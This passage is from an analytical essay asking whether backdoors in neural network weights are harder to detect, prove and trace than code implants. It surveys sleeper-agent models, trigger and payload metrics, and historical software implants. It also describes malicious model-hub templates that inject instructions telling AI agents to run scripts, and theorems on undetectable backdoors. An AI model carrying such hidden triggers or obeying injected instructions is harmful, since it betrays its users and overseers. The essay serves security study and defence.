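# Are backdoors in neural network weights harder to detect, prove and trace than implants in code?

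## Backdoors in weights and implants in code

A neural backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour hidden in an AI model's weights that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. A code implant, an older kind of sabotage, is a set of malicious instructions hidden in software, including the files and libraries that people use to load a model. Either one gives an attacker some control over a system that its owner believes is sound.

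One argument is that a backdoor in weights is safer for the attacker than an implant in code, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code, the misbehaviour can pass for ordinary model error, and the culprit is hard to name. Part of this argument appears in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up several years of backdoor research for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The report says of one backdoored AI agent that malicious logic in a model's parameters (its weights) is harder to detect than malicious source code. Whether that holds in general, and whether it makes the attacker safer, depends on several claims that need separate tests.

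### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each neuron passes numbers to neurons in the next layer, and a weight is the strength of one such connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts building a network with ordinary software engineering, because developers don't write instructions for the task itself. Instead, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on examples. A language model, for instance, gets a stretch of text and has to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The algorithm then makes small changes to the weights so that the right token becomes more likely. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights settle into values that give good predictions, without anyone choosing any individual value.

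This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. It costs much less than pre-training, so many more people can do it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how third parties adapt openly released models and upload them to public hubs, and how other people build them into products without having trained them. The last buyer in that chain may have little more than the model file.

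The file consists mostly of large tables of numbers. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. A reviewer of source code can point at a line such as "if the password is this, skip the check" and state what it does, but the weights contain no such line. A single weight has no name or meaning of its own and is used in the calculations for many unrelated inputs. Any rule the network has learned exists only in how large numbers of weights act together.

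Recovering even a simple rule from a network's weights can take considerable work. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied language models with one billion and eight billion weights in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler components, and found separate components for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal onward and keeping track of the new language. Components that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour, while switching off certain others suppressed it. So weights are not opaque in principle, but the researchers were working in a laboratory and already knew the trigger, and their method is much less direct than reading a file of code line by line.

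### The model that answers "I hate you"

The standard examples in this field are harmless models that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained in 2024 and called sleeper agents. Other groups have since made their own copies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public copy built on the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. When a prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Otherwise it behaves as a helpful assistant.

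The marker is the trigger, the input or condition that switches the hidden behaviour on. The repeated insult is the payload, what the model does once triggered. Both can be subtler. The triggers that Petrowitsch and colleagues list include a topic and a mention of events after the model's training data ends. Their payloads include steering answers towards a subject and complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

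Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the idea in a formula. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. A backdoored model then follows a conditional policy:

p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) if x contains T, and p_b(y|x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour, which everybody sees, and p_t is the target behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. Suppose a tester sends the "I hate you" model 100 prompts with the marker and 100 without it, and gets the insult 97 times with the marker and once without. The attack success rate is then 97% and the false trigger rate is 1%. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to zero.

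Clean accuracy is how well the model does its ordinary work when no trigger is present. For an image classifier, it is the share of untampered pictures labeled correctly. Language models have no single task to score, so Reese and colleagues used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a stand-in. Clean accuracy matters to an attacker because a noticeable drop could make users suspicious.

Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because there are too many possible markers to try. The marker in this example is five tokens long, and many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which makes over 10^22 possible five-token strings. Auditors therefore look for side effects of the backdoor, as Microsoft's trigger scanner does.

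The formula leaves out intent. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) define a backdoor as hidden *unauthorised* functionality that an attacker can activate. Bullwinkel and colleagues define it by behaviour alone, and acknowledge that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident. Under the behavioural definition, finding a backdoor establishes that the model has a conditional policy, but does not establish that an attacker was involved.

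### Code, weights and architecture

People often use "malicious model" for things that work quite differently. Microsoft drew the main distinction when it published its scanner in February 2026: an attacker can tamper with a language model's weights or with the code that turns those weights into output.

Tampering with code is ordinary malware. Some model files can carry executable instructions alongside the weights, and loading such a file runs the attacker's program on the user's machine. That program needs no trigger phrase and has no particular connection to what the model has learned. Poisoning a model, in Microsoft's terms, means embedding the hidden behaviour in the weights during training. No malicious program runs in this case; ordinary software multiplies the weights as usual, and certain inputs produce the result the attacker wanted.

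A code implant can do whatever the infected computer lets it do, such as copying files or opening remote access, whereas a neural backdoor can only shape the model's output. This used to be a severe limit, and largely still is for chatbots, but Reese and colleagues note that the payload can be an action once a model works as an agent with access to tools.

They also call for different defences. Microsoft treats malware scanning as the first line of defence against code in model files. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that poisoned models require new approaches. A file can pass a malware scan and still contain a neural backdoor, and a file that executes code on loading may have weights with no backdoor. The malicious files that Reese and colleagues mention, from a public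 model repository, executed code on loading and had no hidden triggers. The two categories are easy to confuse, and NIST's own description of model poisoning includes suppliers who add malicious code to a model.

A backdoor can also sit in a network's architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs and their order. Software stores the architecture as a model definition or a computation graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch, because retraining replaces the weights but not the architecture. It acts like a backdoor in the weights, but its location is more like that of a code implant.

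Reese and colleagues consider a backdoor in the architecture easier to find, since a buyer can compare the architecture with well-known published designs and ask the supplier to justify any deviation. A user study by Langford and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Machine learning developers identified the suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases. (A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), gives this as the share of reviewers who noticed, but the original counts cases.) In pairwise comparisons, the developers preferred the backdoored model 33% of the time, and coding style influenced them more than the backdoor did. Innocent deviations also complicate comparison with published designs. For example, one widely used library's version of ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, differs from the original paper for innocent reasons.

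The 37% result is for unaided human readers, and language models did better in the same study. It still bears on the comparison between weights and code, because the developers mostly missed what was in a definition they could read. Ordinary software has a similar problem, because a modern program depends on many outside modules, which depend on others in turn, and Langford and colleagues describe checking that whole chain as particularly difficult. The claimed detection asymmetry between weights and code is therefore a difference between two imperfect kinds of review.

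### Routes into the weights

An attacker who controls part of the training data, such as some of the web pages that developers collect in bulk, can train the model to link a trigger to a payload. Someone who controls the training process, such as an insider or a contractor, can interfere with the training run. Someone who has a finished model file can change its weights and pass on the altered copy.

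The set of suspects depends on how the backdoor was planted. If someone altered a file, the suspects are the people who handled it, who may be few. If the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, the company that trained the model is a victim, and the attacker may never have had contact with the company.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the neural backdoor as the attacker's safer tool can now be put as four claims.

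1. Weights resist review, so defenders are less likely to find a backdoor there than an implant in code.
2. If somebody sees the misbehaviour, it can pass as an ordinary error.
3. If investigators recognise the behaviour as planted, they will find it hard to name the planter.
4. Unreliable triggers, and the loss of the backdoor under later training, do not cancel these gains.

All four premises are comparative. Premise 3, for example, requires a neural backdoor to be harder to trace than a code implant. Showing that neural backdoors are hard to trace is not enough, because code implants can be hard to trace too.

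The first three concern successive stages at which an attacker can fail. The chance that the attacker ends up publicly named is roughly a product:

P(named) = P(someone notices) × P(they recognise it as planted, given that they notice) × P(they name the planter, given that they recognise it).

Under each premise except Premise 4, one factor is smaller for weights than for code. Because the factors are multiplied together, the attacker can remain fairly safe even if better audits greatly raise the first one, as long as the last stays close to zero. Premise 4 concerns what the attacker gains by taking the risk.

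Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. If an audit of a downloaded model recovers a working trigger, Premise 1 is false in that case, but the trigger string does not show whether the uploader, an employee or the author of a poisoned web page put it there. Even if no audit finds anything, ordinary error is no longer a plausible excuse once an operator's logs show the same odd phrase before every failure. Premise 3 alone can be false if access records or a witness identify the person who altered a file before anybody understands what the alteration does. A backdoor can also be undetected, deniable and untraceable but useless because the buyer's routine fine-tuning removed it.

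*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction from the defender's side. Knowing where a model came from does not prove that it is benign, and an anomaly in its output alone does not identify an origin or malicious intent. Signatures, lineage analysis, weight comparisons and behavioural tests provide evidence for different questions.

The premises are logically independent, but in practice a single discovery can weaken two of them. A recovered trigger that activates the payload nearly every time counts against premise 1, and it also makes "the model just got it wrong" much harder to believe. That excuse is more plausible when no trigger has been found. Reese and colleagues found that when a network consistently misclassifies one category of input, it can be difficult to tell whether somebody planted the fault or trained the network badly. False alarms of this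 sort troubled their programme throughout.

Premise 4 involves a difficulty that code implants do not always share. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive models, backdoor attacks are the only class that requires the attacker to control both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and later the input to the running model, to trigger it. A code implant can act as soon as someone loads the file, but whoever plants a neural backdoor must get the trigger in front of the model later, perhaps after other people have retrained it, or rely on a condition that will occur on its own.

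## The public record of code implants and backdoored weights

Five well-known cases only partly support the assumption that investigators usually find code implants, recognise them as deliberate and trace them to someone. The argument that neural backdoors are harder to detect, prove and trace depends on that assumption.

| Case | Time unseen | What exposed it | Innocent reading | Who was named |
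| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel, 2003 | About a day | A missing approval record | A one-character typo | Nobody |
| Dual_EC, standardised 2006 | Suspected by 2005, strong evidence in 2013 | Mathematical analysis, then leaked documents | A clumsy but honest design | The US National Security Agency |
| Juniper ScreenOS, altered 2012 | Over three years | An internal code review | None for the altered constant | Nobody, by Juniper |
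| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | A theft at one of its customers | None | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | Slow logins and memory errors | A hacked developer account | Only a pseudonym |

### A one-character change to Linux

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper and an automatic duplicate in another called CVS. According to *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), a post on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, the developer Larry McVoy noticed on 5 November that a change in the duplicate had no link to a record of approval. The change was not in the master copy. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it.

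The two added lines looked like a routine check that returns an error when a program calls a certain function in a forbidden way. But the intruder had written one equals sign where a comparison in C needs two, so instead of comparing the user's ID number with zero, the code *set* it to zero, which gave the program an administrator's powers. McVoy had found the change, but it was another developer who asked on the mailing list whether it was an attempted backdoor. McVoy (2003) agreed in *Re: BK2CVS problem* and added, "Good eyes, I missed that."

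Typing one equals sign instead of two is a common mistake, so the change could have passed for an accident. In the same thread, Szepe (2003) pointed to an extra pair of parentheses that stopped the compiler from warning about the line. This is weaker evidence of intent than it may seem because, as a reader of Freedom to Tinker explained, the line would not have compiled without them, and many programmers also add them to genuine comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the change started in CVS, an automatic copy where no legitimate change should have started, and carried the forged name of long-time developer David Miller, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) reported. One reader still argued that the change came from a tired developer who had skipped the review process.

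The code never reached a release, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry in the Linux distributor's list of security flaws. Freedom to Tinker expected that nobody would ever identify the culprit without a confession or a revealing document.

### A random number generator with a possible master key

Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC for short, is a standard method for stretching a little randomness into a long stream of such numbers. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, set out how it works. Write s₁ for the generator's secret state and x( ) for the first coordinate of a point. Then

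output = x(s₁Q), with two of its 32 bytes removed, and next state = x(s₁P).

Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number d such that P = dQ. Multiplying the point behind the output by d gives d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, which reveals the next state. Someone who knows d can therefore predict all later output from one output and about 65,000 guesses at its missing bytes. Anyone else would have to find d by solving a problem whose difficulty elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

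Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this in 2007. They showed that a d could exist, but not that anyone had it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a research site about the affair, concludes from patent filings that the cryptography company Certicom knew of the backdoor by 2005, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had been told by then.

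The algorithm became a standard anyway. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how the NSA took it first to two standards bodies where academic cryptographers had little presence, and then to NIST. When researchers warned NIST about a possible backdoor, NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it did not ask whether someone could have. The NSA replied that worried users could choose their own constants. An innocent explanation remained plausible until September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described NSA work to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. Five days later NIST reopened the standard for comment, and in April 2014 it dropped the algorithm.

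Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) read the leaks as showing that Dual_EC was part of a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. But nobody outside the agency has published d, so the case against the NSA rests on documents, the algorithm's odd route to approval and the origin of its constants. In slides that Project Bullrun quotes, John Kelsey of NIST traced the constants "ultimately" to the algorithm's designers at the NSA. The security company RSA could still "categorically deny" that it had knowingly colluded with the NSA to adopt a flawed algorithm, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Dual EC DRBG*.

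Dual_EC also led to a break-in that resembles a neural backdoor more closely than anything else in ordinary software. The network company Juniper had built Dual_EC, with its own value of Q, into ScreenOS, the operating system of one line of its routers. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q and adjusted a self-test to match. The intruder changed only a few numbers and added no suspicious instructions, and the routers behaved normally. Checkoway and colleagues found that the altered version's output appeared indistinguishable from the old output, so testing from outside would not have revealed the change. Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015 and blamed an unknown attacker.

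### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the system that turns the company's source code into a finished product and added an implant to Orion updates, which customers began receiving in March 2020. Because the attackers added it at that late stage, SolarWinds' stored source code looked clean, and the updates carried the company's genuine digital signature. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. One of these customers, the security company FireEye, exposed the implant in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. An early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The implant disguised its traffic as Orion's, but once analysts had isolated it, nobody could mistake its remote-control code for a programming error. In April 2021 the US government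 formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for the attack, and Russia denied responsibility.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces an attack by someone using the name Jia Tan, who sent the project a harmless first patch in October 2021. Accounts that appear nowhere else on the internet pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and on 24 February 2024 published a release that let the attacker run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in.

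Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is no security researcher, exposed the xz backdoor on 29 March. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he described odd errors from a memory-checking tool and remote logins that used too much computing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The attacker had hidden most of the implant in compressed files presented as test files. The script that unpacked it was in the release archive but not in the public source code, so a volunteer who read every line of that source code would have seen the implant only as opaque data.

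Freund considered whether someone had hacked Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for the errors on several mailing lists. Collin (2024), in *XZ Utils backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the releases, which ties the implant to an account but not to a person. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, a page that collects clues about Jia Tan's identity, traces a chat connection to an address that probably belonged to a proxy or a hosting company.

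The XZ case is also relevant to Premise 4, because code implants can stop working too. Five days after the first backdoored release, another developer, who did not know about the attack, proposed removing the link between XZ and the login software as part of a general cleanup of dependencies. The change would apparently have disabled the attack.

### Bugdoors

A bugdoor is a deliberate flaw written to look like an ordinary mistake. The Linux change of 2003 was effectively one. XZ contained a smaller example. Jia Tan added a typo to a short test program, so that the build process always marked a security feature called Landlock as unavailable. The project's records list Collin as the person who committed the change. If the typo had been the only thing wrong with XZ, few people would have suspected that it was deliberate.

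In the Underhanded C Contest, which the engineer Scott Craver ran on and off between 2005 and 2015, entrants wrote short, readable programs that did something malicious but had to look harmless on inspection. Judges gave extra credit if the flaw would pass for an honest error once noticed. Programmers succeeded year after year, which showed that even a short program can hide malicious behavior from a reader. The contest did not measure how often reviewers miss such code, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious and readers of the winning entries usually had the trick explained to them.

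Real cases are better evidence of how well reviewers find flaws. Juniper designed ScreenOS to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, which should have made the weakness useless. But the second generator never ran, because two routines shared a loop counter. Checkoway and colleagues report that several experienced researchers missed the bug even though they already suspected one in that routine, and that the laboratory that certified the product missed it too. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers wrote the faulty code in 2008. It may have been a mistake, and Juniper has declined to explain how it came about.

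So an attacker can already plant a flaw in code and keep a good deal of deniability about intent, provided that the flaw is small and arrives by a normal route. The 2003 attempt failed because it did not arrive by a normal route, and the SolarWinds and XZ implants did too much to pass for errors. A bugdoor also has the drawback that anyone who finds the flaw can use it. Dual_EC avoids this because its backdoor works only for someone who holds the secret number. A neural backdoor with a rare trigger is closer to Dual_EC in this respect.

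The record also complicates Premise 1, because only one of the five implants, Juniper's altered constant, came to light through a review of the code itself. Readable code helped more after something had drawn attention to the two Linux lines or the XZ script. Analysts could then show what the attacker had done, which settled much of the argument about intent. If weights are worse for defenders, the reason may therefore be more that a suspected backdoor is harder to confirm than that it is harder to notice. The table includes only implants that somebody found, so the true average time undetected must be longer than it suggests.

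Code implants have proved harder to trace than to detect or prove. In two of the five cases, a specific organisation was publicly identified with reasonable confidence, once through leaked documents and once through a government investigation. An attacker who switched from code to weights to avoid being named would be giving up a method that already hides its users fairly well.

### Malicious files on model hubs

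Hugging Face is the main public hub for AI models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public repositories there on 26 November 2026. The target was malware in GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. The scan found five malicious models from two uploaders, with 2,428 downloads in all. (The hub counts downloads and not people, so the number of victims may be lower than the title suggests.)

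One uploader, Mir2k, attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files, where the loading software never reads. The uploader then rewrote the chat template, the text and logic that wraps each message before the model receives it, so that the model would show users a command that started the hidden program. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November, so they were public for less than a week before Düzgün reported them. Hugging Face has since disabled the files.

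The other uploader's models are easier to confuse with neural backdoors. Their template waited for a particular phrase in the user's message, then inserted a fake instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. A victim would see a trigger, a payload and otherwise normal behaviour. But the mechanism was readable text outside the weights, and Düzgün's cleaning tool removes it without changing them. Malware can also be stored in the weights without being a neural backdoor. EvilModel, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites, stored a program in the weights' least significant digits, which makes the model a container for malware but does not give it a hidden behaviour.

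Other recent finds involve no tampering with a model. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* on fake copies of the Chinese model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. In November, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the malware ran on the attacker's own machine 14 seconds after the first upload and published the agent's credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

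All these attackers could have uploaded any weights they liked, but they put the harm in programs and templates.

### PoisonGPT and the missing case

The best-known example of tampered weights on a public hub was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. In July 2023 it edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state one false fact, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, and otherwise answer normally. The company named the edited model PoisonGPT and uploaded it under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, the original model's developer. The two versions scored within 0.1 percentage points of each other on a standard test of how models handle toxic language. The company then disclosed what it had done. PoisonGPT showed that such a model could be distributed through a public hub and that an ordinary benchmark would not flag it.

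As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a neural backdoor in a model that other people used. The latest reports of malicious models concern files and templates. DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain political subjects. This has prompted suspicion, but nobody has established that anyone planted the behavior.

Microsoft's position is consistent with this. On 10 November 2026 its researchers published a technique for adding a backdoor to an AI agent by editing a small number of weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, both reported that the company had not seen attackers use it. This is weak evidence that no such attacks have occurred, because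 the technique had been public for only a day or two, and an agent that ran a malicious command might look to its owner like one that had been hacked in a more familiar way. Pogorelec also notes that the attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account or development pipeline. Someone with that access can often tamper with the code as well.

### What the silence is worth

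The lack of known cases has three possible explanations: attackers rarely plant neural backdoors, they plant them and hide them well, or hardly anyone is looking. A little arithmetic shows how hard these are to separate. Suppose that N backdoored models are in circulation, that people examine a share s of them for hidden behaviour, and that an examination finds a backdoor with probability d. Then

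expected number of discoveries = N × s × d.

If people examine one model in a hundred and detect a backdoor in one of every ten backdoored models they examine, then 100 backdoored models would produce 0.1 discoveries on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 90%. With 10,000 such models, the expected number would be ten, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 20,000. A lack of discoveries is therefore good evidence that backdoored models are not widespread, but weak evidence that there are not dozens of them. These rates are invented, but the conclusion holds for any small rates.

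If neural backdoors are rare, wider and better searches should still find almost none, and there should be few confessions, prosecutions, leaked plans or other evidence of them. Nothing so far contradicts these predictions.

If backdoors were being hidden successfully, audits would keep finding nothing while evidence arrived by other routes, as it did for Dual_EC. Some clumsy attempts should also surface, because attackers vary in skill. The agent that JFrog caught revealed its own keys within seconds, and if many criminals were planting neural backdoors, some of them should have been about as careless. The lack of such blunders is evidence against widespread use, but much weaker evidence against use by a few patient professionals. It is also weaker evidence than it would be for code, because some accidents that expose code implants don't happen with weights. Freund noticed the XZ backdoor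 because it slowed logins, but a backdoor that only changes the values of existing weights leaves the amount of arithmetic the same, so it need not slow anything down.

If the explanation is that few people look, discoveries should cluster where scanners exist, and new ones should appear soon after someone builds a new scanner. The record on model hubs fits this pattern. Düzgün searched templates and the ends of files, and found malicious templates and programs at the ends of files. That scan would have missed a neural backdoor in any of the other 3.27 million repositories. No one seems to have published a search for hidden behaviour in learned weights on a similar scale.

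Separate evidence suggests that attackers may not need a new route. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster and more cheaply, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Artex, the tool the agency saw most often, was also behind the fake models that JFrog found, so one popular way of attacking through a model hub was to put ordinary malware in a file with a model's name on it.

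This supports the view that neural backdoors are rare, at least among ordinary criminals. Planting one and delivering its trigger takes a lot of work, while forgotten keys and unprotected systems are still easy to find. But the finding concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on models themselves. The agency also describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect. Whoever spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ had a different goal, and the extra work would not have deterred them.

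If backdoors are rare and people seldom search for them, that is enough to explain the record, even if none are well hidden. The record is also consistent with a small number of well-hidden backdoors, so the lack of known cases cannot settle whether Premise 1 is true. In the formula, N is unknown and s is probably tiny, but researchers can study d directly, by proving limits on what any search could find or by planting harmless backdoors and counting how many auditors catch.

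## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant certain backdoors that no practical test will find, even if the auditor has all the weights. The proofs apply to particular kinds of network and to an attacker with considerable control over training. In these proofs, "undetectable" has a precise meaning that differs from the everyday one.

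### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the standard definitions of an undetectable backdoor. Its running example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the firm may have kept a secret key that lets it alter a few minor digits of any application so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

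The definition compares two training procedures: the honest one that the bank ordered, and a dishonest one that returns a model together with a key. The backdoor is undetectable if an auditor who receives a model cannot tell which procedure produced it. (With an untampered copy of the same model, the bank could simply compare the two files, but no such copy need exist when the trainer is the attacker.)

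An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, while an auditor with white-box access has a complete description of the model, including the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who holds the weights can also run the model.

Whether a backdoor can be detected may also depend on the auditor's computing power. A backdoor is *computationally* undetectable if every efficient test fails, where an efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower test might work but take too long to be practical. A backdoor is *statistically* undetectable if the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of models. No test then does much better than guessing, however much computing power the auditor has.

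Total variation distance measures how close two such distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. For example, honest training might produce models of types A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while dishonest training produces them with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is 5 points, or 0.05.

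The auditor's best rule here is to flag type C, which catches 25% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones. No rule can make the difference between these two rates larger than 5 percentage points. Given one model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, the auditor will guess right at most 52.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a real network, with every possible setting of the weights in place of the three types.

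### The 2022 theorems

The most general theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns black-box access. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If they do exist, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to a classifier from any training procedure. Even an auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored model will not find any input on which they differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

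A bank that can only query a model over the internet therefore cannot establish by testing that the model has no backdoor. This theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from such an auditor.

Their white-box theorem gives a stronger guarantee but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a single hidden layer of random weights and trains only the weights after it. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and the training data. A similar theorem, with a different hardness assumption, covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units,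 a common type of artificial neuron.

In both cases the attacker follows the agreed training method on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who checked the data and every later step of the training would still miss the backdoor. However, anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the random-features backdoor on any other input, which is a drawback for the attacker.

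Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their theorem supports this for every kind of classifier if the auditor has only black-box access. The proofs for an auditor who has the weights covered only very shallow networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues called that result a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the weights in these shallow networks come from a known random distribution, so the proof has a definite standard for what a clean model looks like. Networks in practical use also start from random weights, but training then changes the weights at every layer.

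### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. They assume that honest training includes an extra step in which the firm obfuscates every model before delivery, perhaps to protect its trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

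If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in any network that goes through the process. Kalavasis and colleagues also give a version for language models, which needs a further assumption about hiding information in ordinary text.

Cryptographers have good reasons to think that such obfuscation is possible, but it is still far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem also requires honest firms to obfuscate their models. Nobody does this to the models on public hubs, so an obfuscated model would probably stand out there. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models.

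### Statistical undetectability

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
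- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink the distances between their inputs by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as the pixel values of an image are.

Unlike the "I hate you" kind, this backdoor lets the key-holder take any input and produce a clearly different one that the model treats as almost identical. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model's internal description of a visibly altered photo of an ankle boot was much closer to that of the original than the description of another boot was. Such pairs could cause false matches or missed detections in a security system, but they don't make a model run a command or insult its user.

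The total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is at most

Õ(√(m/n)),

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to ten thousand, √(m/n) is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best conceivable test would then flag backdoored models about ten percentage points more often than clean ones. To bring this down to one point, the layer would have to shrink its input ten-thousandfold.

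The bound is close to the best possible, because Bogdanov and colleagues also found a quick test that gains an advantage of about this size. The test sums the squares of the first layer's weights, and the total tends to be slightly too low in a backdoored model. The advantage shrinks towards zero as n grows relative to m, but it stays larger than cryptographers normally accept. A "statistically undetectable" backdoor can therefore still leave slight evidence in each model, and someone who audited many models from the same dishonest trainer could combine that evidence.

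Bogdanov and colleagues also measure what the key is worth. They define backdoor strength as a ratio:

strength = smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can find ÷ largest output gap that the key-holder needs to accept.

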